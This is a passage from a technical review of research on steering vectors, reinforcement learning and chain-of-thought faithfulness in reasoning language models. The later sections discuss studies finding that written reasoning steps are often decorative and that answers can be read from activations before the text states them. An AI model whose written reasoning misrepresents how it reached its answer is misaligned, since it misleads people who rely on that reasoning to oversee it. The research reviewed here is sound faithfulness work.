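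Knowledge could enter through training or while the hybrid runs. Training is very unlikely to have stored the answers to the test problems. The training data contained no MATH-500 problems, and Venhoff and colleagues added a separate test of 1,000 problems from the same source. They also trained three sets of vectors for each model pair and used questions outside the tests to choose among them. These precautions don't show whether the vectors added a generally useful habit or activated one the base model already had, since either would help with new problems.

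The October version offers a different defence, that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right words across hundreds of problems, so they must be activating something in the base model. This is convincing for the content of the solutions but less so for their wording. The first-word explanation fits this system especially well, since 15 vectors could each promote a few openings, and the current training objective is to reproduce one token at a time. The current version also trains a network that sets the vectors' strength. For a model with 1,536 numbers in each activation, the first layer of that network has nearly 800,000 weights.

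While the hybrid runs, the reasoning model reads every token and supplies the category. In the October version, it also selected among candidate tokens. The program tried different combinations of steering strength and stretch of earlier text to steer, up to 50 at each position for the smaller models, and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With fewer options, the Llama hybrid's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.4% to 54.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen hybrid's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.6% to 69.4%. The extra options may have helped by allowing a better strength, but they also gave the reasoning model more tokens to choose from. In the current version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's activation.

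Three controls in the October version test which parts of the hybrid matter. All three use QwQ-32B and MATH-500 and keep the bias vector, a general vector that Venhoff and colleagues trained on random samples of QwQ's solutions to capture what those solutions have in common.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 0 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2 | 60 |
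| Bias vector and category vectors, categories chosen at random | 77.8 | 63 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4 | 100 |

The base model answered 33 more questions correctly out of 500 when the right vectors were applied at the right time than when the same vectors were used in random categories. That gap is probably more than chance, but the same base model scored 59.4% in another row of the October results, 20 questions fewer than in this comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The random vectors may also have been too weak for a fair comparison, since they had a length of 1 and the description doesn't say that the trained vectors did.

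These controls show that the category vectors carry specific information and that timing matters, but not where the information came from. A vector that transferred a habit from QwQ would also outperform a random one.

The contrast between the two kinds of training is better evidence against the idea that steering imports skills from the reasoning model. If fitting to a reasoning model's tokens were enough to transfer its skills, the distilled models should have benefited too, but they recovered only 11% of their gap. A sceptic can reply that this method transfers only simple things, which may make up much of the other group's gap.

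The prompts make this reply plausible. In the October version, both the base model and the hybrid were told to explain their reasoning step by step, so the hybrid's gain came on top of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The current version gives them only the question, to rule out the prompt as a source of reasoning. But the reasoning models are still told to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The gap therefore now includes any improvement that instruction would have given the base model, which earlier experiments found can be large. For the smallest model trained by reinforcement learning, 28% of the steering on MATH-500 was used for stating the answer. Some of the 76% may therefore come from writing out steps and finishing properly.

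A stronger control would be to fit the vectors to correct solutions written by the base model, selected from many attempts. If those vectors worked as well, the skill could not have come from the reasoning model. Another control would be to have the reasoning model write the steered tokens, without using vectors. If that recovered as much of the gap, the vectors would have little effect beyond word choice.

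### A backtracking direction the base model doesn't use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Jake Ward and colleagues first looked for a direction in the base model, then tested which model it affects. They used Llama 3.1 8B and its R1-distilled version, the pair for which the October hybrid did worst on MATH-500.

The distilled model wrote replies to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. Ward and colleagues then ran the same replies through both models and computed a mean-difference vector from each model's activations. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The most effective vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence, so they reflect something that precedes the word "Wait".

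Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. So the direction exists before reasoning training, but only the trained model responds to it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues infer that training gave an existing representation a new use. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites other research that fits this inference, finding that reflection emerges during pre-training.

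The backtracking vector had a far larger effect than the alternatives tested, which included random noise, the average activation, and vectors for deduction and restating the problem. Noise also raised the number of "wait"s somewhat, and the text stayed coherent, so a small part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from this vector in particular.

The measure of backtracking was the proportion of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the passages this measure picked out were backtracking when no steering was applied, and about 48% at the two highest steering strengths checked. When the researchers judged the passages themselves, they accepted about 83%. More seriously, the measure may miss backtracking that a base model expresses in other words. It would have missed the turning point in the hybrid's solution above, where the model rejected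 its first answer with "However".

Even if we accept the result, it doesn't contradict the hybrid. Ward and colleagues' vector is an average difference in activations while the base model reads someone else's backtracking, and a direction present during reading need not make the model backtrack when it writes. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to affect what the base model writes, which could find directions that an average misses. Both studies also suggest that something beyond timing changed when Llama learned to imitate R1. If the base model had a complete backtracking mechanism that only needed a signal, we might have expected Ward and colleagues' vector to provide it.

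### One switch or several behaviours

The separate vectors in the first Venhoff study suggest that reasoning involves several behaviours rather than a single switch. Most of the vectors point in fairly different directions, though those for uncertainty and backtracking overlap moderately, and each vector changes its own behaviour. Ward and colleagues' direction doesn't look like a switch even for backtracking alone, because it is present through much of the distilled model's reasoning and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. They suspect it is one of several signals that act together.

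The hybrid gives more mixed evidence. In the October control, one general vector recovered 58% of the gap, and the category vectors with their schedule added another 33 percentage points. The prompt had already asked for steps, so the general vector did not switch on written reasoning. It more likely shifted the whole reply towards QwQ's style, which Venhoff and colleagues expected to include features such as the first person. The categories may also be less distinct inside the model than their names suggest. The cosine similarities between the SAE's directions were close to 1, so Venhoff and colleagues asked a language model to judge how different the categories were instead. In the current version, two categories account for 99% of the steering on MATH-500 for the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, so the schedule there varies little.

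The clearest evidence for a single switch comes from models whose developers built one, such as Qwen3. A few tokens in the prompt select either a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought, or a non-thinking mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its replies grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200.

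To see whether this came from the thinking mode, they had the original model read the same text under both prompts and took the difference between its average activations, v. If δ is the change that training caused in the non-thinking mode, then

α = (δ · v) / ‖v‖²

measures how far the model moved towards thinking, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means the full distance between the modes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, α reached 0.56. Training also moved the activations about as far in directions unrelated to v.

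They then tested whether the accuracy depended on this part of the change. At each layer, they took v and seven other directions that separate the two modes. While the trained model wrote, they replaced its activations along these eight directions with the original model's values for the same tokens. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. In another test, they tripled the trained change in the weights, and in 51% of its replies the model wrote the marker that closes a block of thinking without having opened one. Zhu and colleagues found that enlarging the change raised accuracy to at most 72%, just below the 74% the original model achieves in its thinking mode.

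So a low-dimensional switch can control much of a model's reasoning, at least when training has created two modes to switch between. This doesn't show that a base model has such a switch. It also doesn't rule out separate behaviours, because a switch could turn on a mode in which the model checks, backtracks and tests examples without the switch determining when it does each.

On balance, these experiments are better evidence for several behaviours than for one state that stays the same throughout a solution, but they support the schedule less strongly than the hybrid paper's title suggests. A general shift accounted for more than half of the effect in the one case where Venhoff and colleagues measured it separately. A direct test would replace all the category vectors in the current hybrids with a single vector, trained on the same disagreements and with the same network setting its strength.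 The drop below 76% would measure the contribution of the separate behaviours.

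## Small vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The hybrid's vectors may have carried something over from the reasoning model, because training fitted them to that model's text. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors without a reasoning model's text. They used reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback was whether the model's own answer was right, and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts every weight.

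### One vector per layer

The method freezes all the model's weights and adds one vector to the residual stream after each layer:

h′ = h + s

Each layer has its own vector s, which starts at zero and is the same for every token and problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 entries, so training sets 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The model's own weights, about 8 billion of them, stay frozen, so the vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameter count.

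For each training problem, the model writes several solutions. A solution earns a reward r of 1 if it has the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to

a = r − (average reward for that problem)

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every a is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a serious obstacle for a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, which starts at 0.6% accuracy on GSM8K. If it had a 0.6% chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts would include a correct one for about 10% of problems, and 64 attempts would for about 33%. Sinii and colleagues used 64 attempts for this model and for Llama 3.1 8B, and 16 for two stronger models.

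The table gives percentages for models trained and tested on the same kind of problem, averaged over eight replies to each of 500 questions. Unlike the vectors, LoRA's small changes to the weights can affect each token differently.

| Model | Test set | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
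| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

In seven of the eight rows, the vectors recover 80% to 100% of the gain from training all the weights. In the other row they exceed that gain, but the full training run there looks poor. With the same model, vectors trained only on GSM8K scored 48.7% on MATH, also above the 44.5% from training all the weights on MATH itself. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

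Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with vectors trained on the school word problems of GSM8K, and 22.1% with vectors trained on MATH itself. The similar scores suggest that the vectors learned something general, such as writing out the steps and boxing the answer, rather than the mathematics of either set.

Learning to box the answer may explain much of the jump from near zero. A later study by the same group found that untrained scores depend heavily on the prompt's format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 34.6% on MATH-500 with one template and 7.3% with the template that Sinii and colleagues used for the base version of Llama. The vectors and the full training both started with this handicap, so the comparison between them is fair, but the rise from 1% to 70% doesn't measure how much reasoning the vectors brought out.

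### Reading the vectors as words

The logit lens converts an activation directly into token scores, as if it were the output of the final layer. Sinii and colleagues applied it to the vectors by computing each vector's cosine similarity with the direction that raises a given token's score. They took the 50 tokens with the highest similarity at each layer and asked an OpenAI model to group them by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on GSM8K, the layer-30 vector aligned with connectives such as "because", "therefore" and "however", in several languages. The layer-17 vector aligned with words like "correctness", "precision" and "derive", and the layer-2 vector with programming terms and proper names, including "Antonio", "Pelosi" and "Switzerland".

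The result for layer 30 is plausible, because the model does almost no further processing between that layer and the choice of a word. But at layer 2 the lens skips 29 layers that would transform the vector first. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the names appear because word problems have named characters, and that the layer-17 vector helps the model verify each step. Little evidence supports either explanation. A language model that has to find topics in 50 tokens will usually find some, and the researchers don't report what it finds for random vectors.

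### One layer at a time

Training all the vectors together makes it hard to tell what each one does. In the later study, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a single layer and repeated this for every layer of two models. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME. In every row except the second, the program drew each token at random in proportion to its probability.

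| What was trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Nothing, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Best single vector | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Training one vector of 3,584 numbers at layer 16 of Qwen gives 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. But the second row shows that always taking the most likely token, with no training, gives about a third of the gain from full training for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. So part of what reinforcement learning did was make the models less erratic. When every model takes the most likely token, the vectors come less close to full training than the headline comparison suggests. Training all the weights then raises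 Llama from 21.5% to 28.4%, while the vectors at all layers raise it to 25.8%, a little over 60% of the gain. For Qwen the share is 84%.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because it acts directly on the token scores. In Qwen, it mostly raises the score of "To" as the first word of the reply, and forcing the reply to start with "To" recovers most of the vector's benefit. In Llama, it mostly raises the score of "Step". When the model always picked the most likely token, forcing "Step" worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also changes the scores after the first word, which can do harm.

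The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer, which applies attention and then an MLP that transforms each token's activation separately. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points to see which part mattered. In Qwen, when they added it after the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of its full gain, and a vector trained at that point did as well as the original.

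The rest of the gain passes through attention but doesn't depend on where attention looks. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, one per token, with weights p that sum to 1. If steering adds the same t to each of them, the output is

Σ pᵢ(vᵢ + t) = Σ pᵢvᵢ + t

The head adds t regardless of which tokens it attends to, so the vector improves the answers without changing which parts of the earlier text the model draws on. Besides "To", the vector makes "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", and a new line or a code comment more likely in place of the rest of a sentence. Sinii and colleagues think these changes may keep the model from finishing too early. In Llama, too, most of the gain bypassed attention, but they could not trace the remainder to any one head.

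The vectors in the middle layers help most, and nobody has yet explained how. Forcing the reply to begin with "To" raises Qwen's accuracy by 10 or 11 points, to about 25%, while the best middle-layer vector raises it to 40%. The opening word can't explain the further gain of about 15 points, but the vector's effect on later words might, because it acts on every token of the reply.

In both models, the change that an early layer's vector causes in later layers is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers. This suggests that reasoning doesn't have one direction that persists through the network. Yet in Qwen, the changes become similar by the end of the network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 between vectors from any two layers except the last. Vectors trained at different layers seem to produce much the same final effect in different ways. The direction at a given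 layer still matters. At layers 14 and 15, Sinii and colleagues trained replacements perpendicular to the original vector, and these did worse.

### Moving the vectors to another model

Sinii and colleagues also added the vectors trained for one model to a closely related model with the same number and size of layers. They express the gain as a percentage of what the recipient gains from vectors trained for it. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain. The figure was 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for a score of −34%.

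Some of these shares rest on small differences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains only three points from its own vectors, so the 55% is a gain of less than two points and the −34% is a loss of one. The Llama result comes from a test in which the instruction-tuned model used the base model's prompt template. It scored only 3.3% there without vectors, and the borrowed vectors raised this to 17.0%. With the template from the main experiments, the same vectors left its accuracy essentially unchanged, at 11.7% against 11.8%, though its own vectors raised it to 26.1%. The borrowed vectors may have mostly helped the model cope with an unfamiliar template. Each transfer was between models of the same family, so the results don't show whether unrelated models share such directions.

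### Whether training teaches or elicits

The abstract of the ICML 2025 workshop version of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* concludes that the necessary reasoning skills already exist in the base model. It argues that reinforcement learning must mainly strengthen existing abilities, because a vector can only strengthen what the network already computes, and vectors do nearly as well as full reinforcement learning. The abstract that Sinii and colleagues published at EMNLP that November omits this conclusion and presents the result as a limit on how many parameters must be trained for good reasoning.

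The narrower claim is safer because the first premise is an assumption, as Sinii and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a unit in the network computes ReLU(x − 5), and x never exceeds 3 in normal use, so the unit always outputs zero. Adding 4 to x makes the unit compute ReLU(x − 1), which is 2 when x is 3. The model now does a calculation it never did before, even though its weights haven't changed. Calling that calculation latent would stretch the word to cover everything the frozen weights could compute with any added vector.

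An experiment without vectors supports the conclusion better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is above 99%. If training raises the chance to 90% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, pass@1 rises to 63% and pass@128 falls to 70%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve three of the problems.

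Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on every mathematics benchmark they tried, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and with Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, and the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also report that the base models assign substantial probability to the solutions the trained models write, as one would expect if training mostly selected among existing solutions.

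With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Random guessing would solve an AIME problem 64% of the time in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain. On AIME it had solved seven, and five of the six chains they could judge were sound. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME. The AIME check is small, but given enough attempts the base model also overtook the trained one on programming tasks, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely.

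Distilled models, by contrast, learned from a stronger model's solutions and could solve problems that their base models could not solve even in many attempts. This agrees with the hybrid experiments, which worked far better for models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled ones. The two studies use quite different methods, so their agreement adds some support to the finding.

The main weakness in Yue and colleagues' argument is what they count as an ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 99%, it succeeds nine times in ten. Under pass@1024, which requires only one success in 1,024 attempts, the base model would probably already count as able to solve the problem. Yet most people would say that a student who improved that much had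 learned something. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, but reply that the numbers of attempts they use are practical. That reply deals with random tokens but leaves open how reliable a model must be before we say it has an ability.

A second objection concerns the training. The models in the main mathematics comparison trained on GSM8K and the MATH training set, and reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success. If a curriculum, which starts with easier problems, first raised that chance to one in 50, 28% of batches would contain a success, and reinforcement learning could improve the model from there. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity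 in LLMs* (2026) ends with "Beyond the Base Model", which contradicts Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues might not object, since they present their result as a finding about current methods and call for larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

For short training runs on problems that the base model sometimes solves, the evidence favours elicitation. The results from trained vectors are consistent with this, as is the finding that choosing the most likely token at each step gives part of the gain without any training. This evidence does not justify the same conclusion about all reinforcement learning. A long run with a curriculum could build each new skill on the last, and every stage would look like elicitation compared with the one before.

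### What a trained vector shows about the untrained model

Even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the model already has, the vectors are weak evidence for the mode claim. Training optimized them to raise accuracy, so its success shows that the frozen weights can produce more accurate answers when such a vector is added. It doesn't show that the model normally makes the same change to its own activations when a prompt asks for steps, or that full training would produce that change.

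To check whether the model uses these directions, a researcher could ask an unsteered model to reason in steps, measure whether its activations move along the trained vector at each layer, and then remove that movement to see whether the steps disappear. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did something similar for Qwen3, but they started from the difference between two modes its developers had trained into it. For a vector trained on reward alone, a link to the model's ordinary behaviour would still have to be demonstrated.

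The vector results also neither support nor weaken the claim about where a model reasons. The steered models write out their solutions, and the vectors' clearest known effects are on the text: they make a model open with "To" or "Step", write "calculations" instead of "solution", or start a new line where the sentence would have continued. Testing where the reasoning happens would require interfering with the written steps.

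## A direction that decides whether a written step is used

A vector can make a model write out its solution without the model using what it wrote. One way to test whether the model uses a step is to alter that step and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for individual sentences in long chains of thought, then looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether the model uses a given sentence.

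### A score for each step

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a model is given a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 and must find the distance between O, the centre of the circle through the corners, and I, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. In its chain of thought, the model first finds the radii of the two circles, R = 65/8 and r = 4. It then uses Euler's formula, OI² = R(R − 2r), to get OI = √65/8. The researchers change the 2r in the written formula to 3r. If the model was relying on that step, its confidence in √65/8 should fall.

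This test misses steps that repeat or check earlier work. Suppose the chain had also found the distance from coordinates. The model could then take the answer from either derivation, and altering one would change little even if the model normally uses both. So Zhao and colleagues add a second test, in which they alter the numbers in all the earlier steps, for example to R = 35/4 and r = 2, and measure whether the intact step still raises the model's confidence in its original answer.

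Let P(C, s) be that confidence after the earlier steps C and the step s, with a prime for an altered version. The score is

TTS = ½·( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| )

TTS stands for True-Thinking Score and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose altering a step lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.10 when the earlier steps are also altered. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.60, which is 0.31. The first test alone would make the step look useless. Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores near zero decorative.

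To alter a step, the program shifts each number in the sentence by 1, 2 or 3, or deletes the sentence if it has no numbers. To measure confidence, it cuts the chain off after the step and adds the words "The final result is".

### How few steps score highly

On AIME problems from 2020 to 2024, the steps written by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average score of about 0.03. 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, including 2.3% that scored above 0.7, so the top 6.4% must account for most of the total. Zhao and colleagues describe the same pattern of many low scores and a few high ones for easier mathematics problems from MATH and the AMC school competitions, and for a set of common-sense questions.

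In some steps with very low scores, the model appears to check its work. About 12% of these self-checks scored below 0.005 in the distilled Qwen model, and 21% did in Nemotron-1.5B, a small Nvidia reasoning model. In one example, the model finds that an octagon has a side of 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", works out √2 to eight decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005, so no alteration moved the model's confidence by as much as one percentage point. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks instead for shifts in reasoning partway through a chain that coincide with a gain in accuracy, and finds them extremely rare.

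Low scores are harder to interpret for early steps. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model has to answer after the fifth. It will probably fail whether or not the fifth step is intact, so both differences will be close to zero, even if all the later steps build on that one. This could explain why later steps score higher on average, and why the hard AIME problems have as many low scores as the easier sets. Zhao and colleagues take the AIME result as evidence against the common view that harder problems make chains more faithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) supports the common view. In its tests of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the causal effect of written steps rose about sixteenfold between easier and harder numerical tasks.

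### Why an answer can survive an altered step

An answer that doesn't change may also rest on other written steps, and the second test only partly addresses this. The octagon check has several sentences, and the program scores each one separately. In the first test, the rest of the solution is intact and still gives 4.14. In the second, the program alters everything before the sentence, including the earlier part of the check, so the sentence scores highly only if it outweighs the wrong numbers before it. The model could therefore rely on the check as a whole even if no single sentence scores highly.

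*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) shows how repetitive these chains can be. Across four models and all five difficulty levels of MATH-500, deleting a single step left the answer unchanged more than 90% of the time. A judge was given the shortened chain and produced the answer. Unless the judge solved the problems itself, the remaining text must have been enough to reach the answer, so results like this can be explained without unwritten reasoning.

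*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its deletion test would make a model that reasons by several routes look decorative. It argues that this explanation fails for the models it classes as decorative, and that shuffling the steps gives consistent results. Shuffling is weak support because it leaves every intermediate result in the text, so a model with several written routes should still reach the answer after shuffling.

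Alternatively, the model may detect the error and correct it. With R = 65/8 and r = 4, the altered Euler formula gives OI² ≈ −31.5, which is impossible for a squared length. If the model still answers √65/8 for this reason, its low score would reflect careful use of the text.

The model would also not have written the altered steps itself, so its reaction to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared such edits with resampling, in which the model writes the rest of the chain many times and the researcher selects the versions with the desired property. In decision-making tasks, the edits had small and unstable effects by comparison. Because a model will often write the content of a deleted sentence again, they also counted how many times they had to resample before that content stopped coming back.

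*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, without editing the chain, how much each step changes the model's chance of success when it continues from there. For Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, a typical chain had at least one step that produced a lasting change of 0.1 or more in this chance. When the prompt contained a cue to the answer, most chains had no such step. Some chains therefore do seem to be decorative, at least when the prompt supplies an answer. But the result without a cue is a reason to doubt that the low scores on mathematics problems mean the written work is mostly decorative.

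### Steering the use of a step

Zhao and colleagues used the scores to build a steering vector from AMC problems. The vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored zero. They added it at one layer to every token of the step under test.

In the engagement test, the model gives the right answer before a step and still gives it after reading an altered version of that step. The researchers add the vector to the altered step and count how often the answer becomes wrong. In the disengagement test, the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one after reading the altered step. The researchers subtract the vector and count how often the right answer returns.

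The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, at whichever layer worked best. The random vectors have the same length as the direction. DropStep is a direction made the same way, but from steps chosen by how much removing each one changes the model's confidence.

| Model and problems | Engagement: TTS direction | Random | DropStep | Disengagement: TTS direction | Random | DropStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
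| Qwen 7B, AMC | 55.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 69.2 | 30.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME | 55.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Llama 8B, AMC | 17.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 14.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 8B, AIME | 38.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 47.1 | 29.4 | 41.1 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AMC | 35.7 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
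| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH | 59.5 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME | 39.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

In the engagement experiments, the direction flipped about half of Qwen's answers, while random vectors flipped almost none. Averaged over the nine rows, the direction flipped 40% of answers and random vectors flipped 6%. The effect was much smaller for Llama on AMC and MATH. A fourth method, multiplying the model's attention to the step by 100 at one layer, flipped 24.8% of Llama's answers on AMC, more than the direction did.

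Zhao and colleagues describe the disengagement effects as far stronger than those of random vectors, but this is true mainly for Qwen. On average, the direction restored 57% of the right answers and random vectors restored 38%. The percentages for Llama on MATH are consistent with 48 cases, in which the direction restored 26 answers, a random vector 23 and DropStep 25. We should expect random vectors to do well here because the model already had the right answer before the altered step, so anything that garbles the step can bring that answer back.

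A vector is less likely to make a model follow an error by accident, but the engagement test counts any wrong answer as a flip, not just the one the error implies. A vector that disrupts the model's reasoning in a particular way could therefore pass, even if random vectors rarely do.

A further experiment makes this less likely. Zhao and colleagues took chains with a decorative self-check and altered the steps before it until the model answered wrongly, but left the check intact. In their example, the problem is to find the smallest average of four different positive even integers, which is 20/4 = 5. After the alterations, the model answered 6 despite the check. With the vector added to the check, it answered 5. At the best layer, steering restored the right answer in 52% of such cases, and disruption alone would seldom produce a right answer.

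Even so, the vector may not make the model think through the step, as Zhao and colleagues say it does. High-scoring steps tend to come late, where a chain states its results, so the direction may partly represent "this is the result". If so, adding it would encourage the model to copy a number from the step when completing "The final result is". To distinguish copying from reasoning, the researchers could apply the vector to altered steps that contain only an intermediate value, and check whether the new answer follows from that value.

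In Qwen, the direction worked best at layers 15 to 22 of 28 on all three sets of problems, and the best layer for the self-checks matched these results. In the examples Zhao and colleagues examined, adding the direction increased the model's attention to the step, and subtracting it reduced that attention. But scaling the attention directly at one layer usually had much less effect in the engagement test. They suggest that the model first determines whether to use a step and only then adjusts its attention, but they leave this for future work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that adding vectors did not change faithfulness at the layers it tested, which is a reason for caution. It leaves open whether other layers or other kinds of intervention would have worked.

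These experiments bear more directly on the claim about where a model reasons than experiments with vectors that start a chain of thought. The written chain stays the same, and a change to the activations determines whether an error in it reaches the answer, so someone who read only the chain could not tell whether it did.

The results still don't support the general form of the location claim. The disengagement test includes only cases where, without steering, changing a number in the text changed the answer, so the model was using what it had written in those cases. The ignored errors in the engagement test aren't evidence of unwritten reasoning either. That test includes only problems the model could already answer correctly from the earlier steps, so those steps may have supplied the answer.

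### Answers readable before the text states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that doesn't depend on altering the chain. They studied how early in a chain one can tell which answer the model will give, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, the harder part of GPQA.

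They compared three methods. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final choice from its activations so far. Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens to weight most. The second method cuts the chain off and makes the model answer immediately. The third gives the partial chain to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which answer, if any, the text has reached.

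On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between how fast Gemini's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rise over the chain. The difference would be about 0.5 if the probe stayed at 90% while Gemini rose from 40% to 90%, and zero if both rose together. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

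When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's eventual answer before the first step, and its prediction stayed steady throughout. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, however, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at around step 38, when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

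For questions that mostly require recall, this is good evidence for a limited version of the location claim. The model can often give its final answer without the chain, and usually keeps that answer after writing one. But part of the gap comes from Gemini's instructions, which allowed it to name no answer if the text had not yet reached one. A genuine comparison of four options that ends with a choice would also produce a gap. Nor does an early prediction show that the model ignored the chain, since the model might have changed its answer if the chain had revealed a problem.

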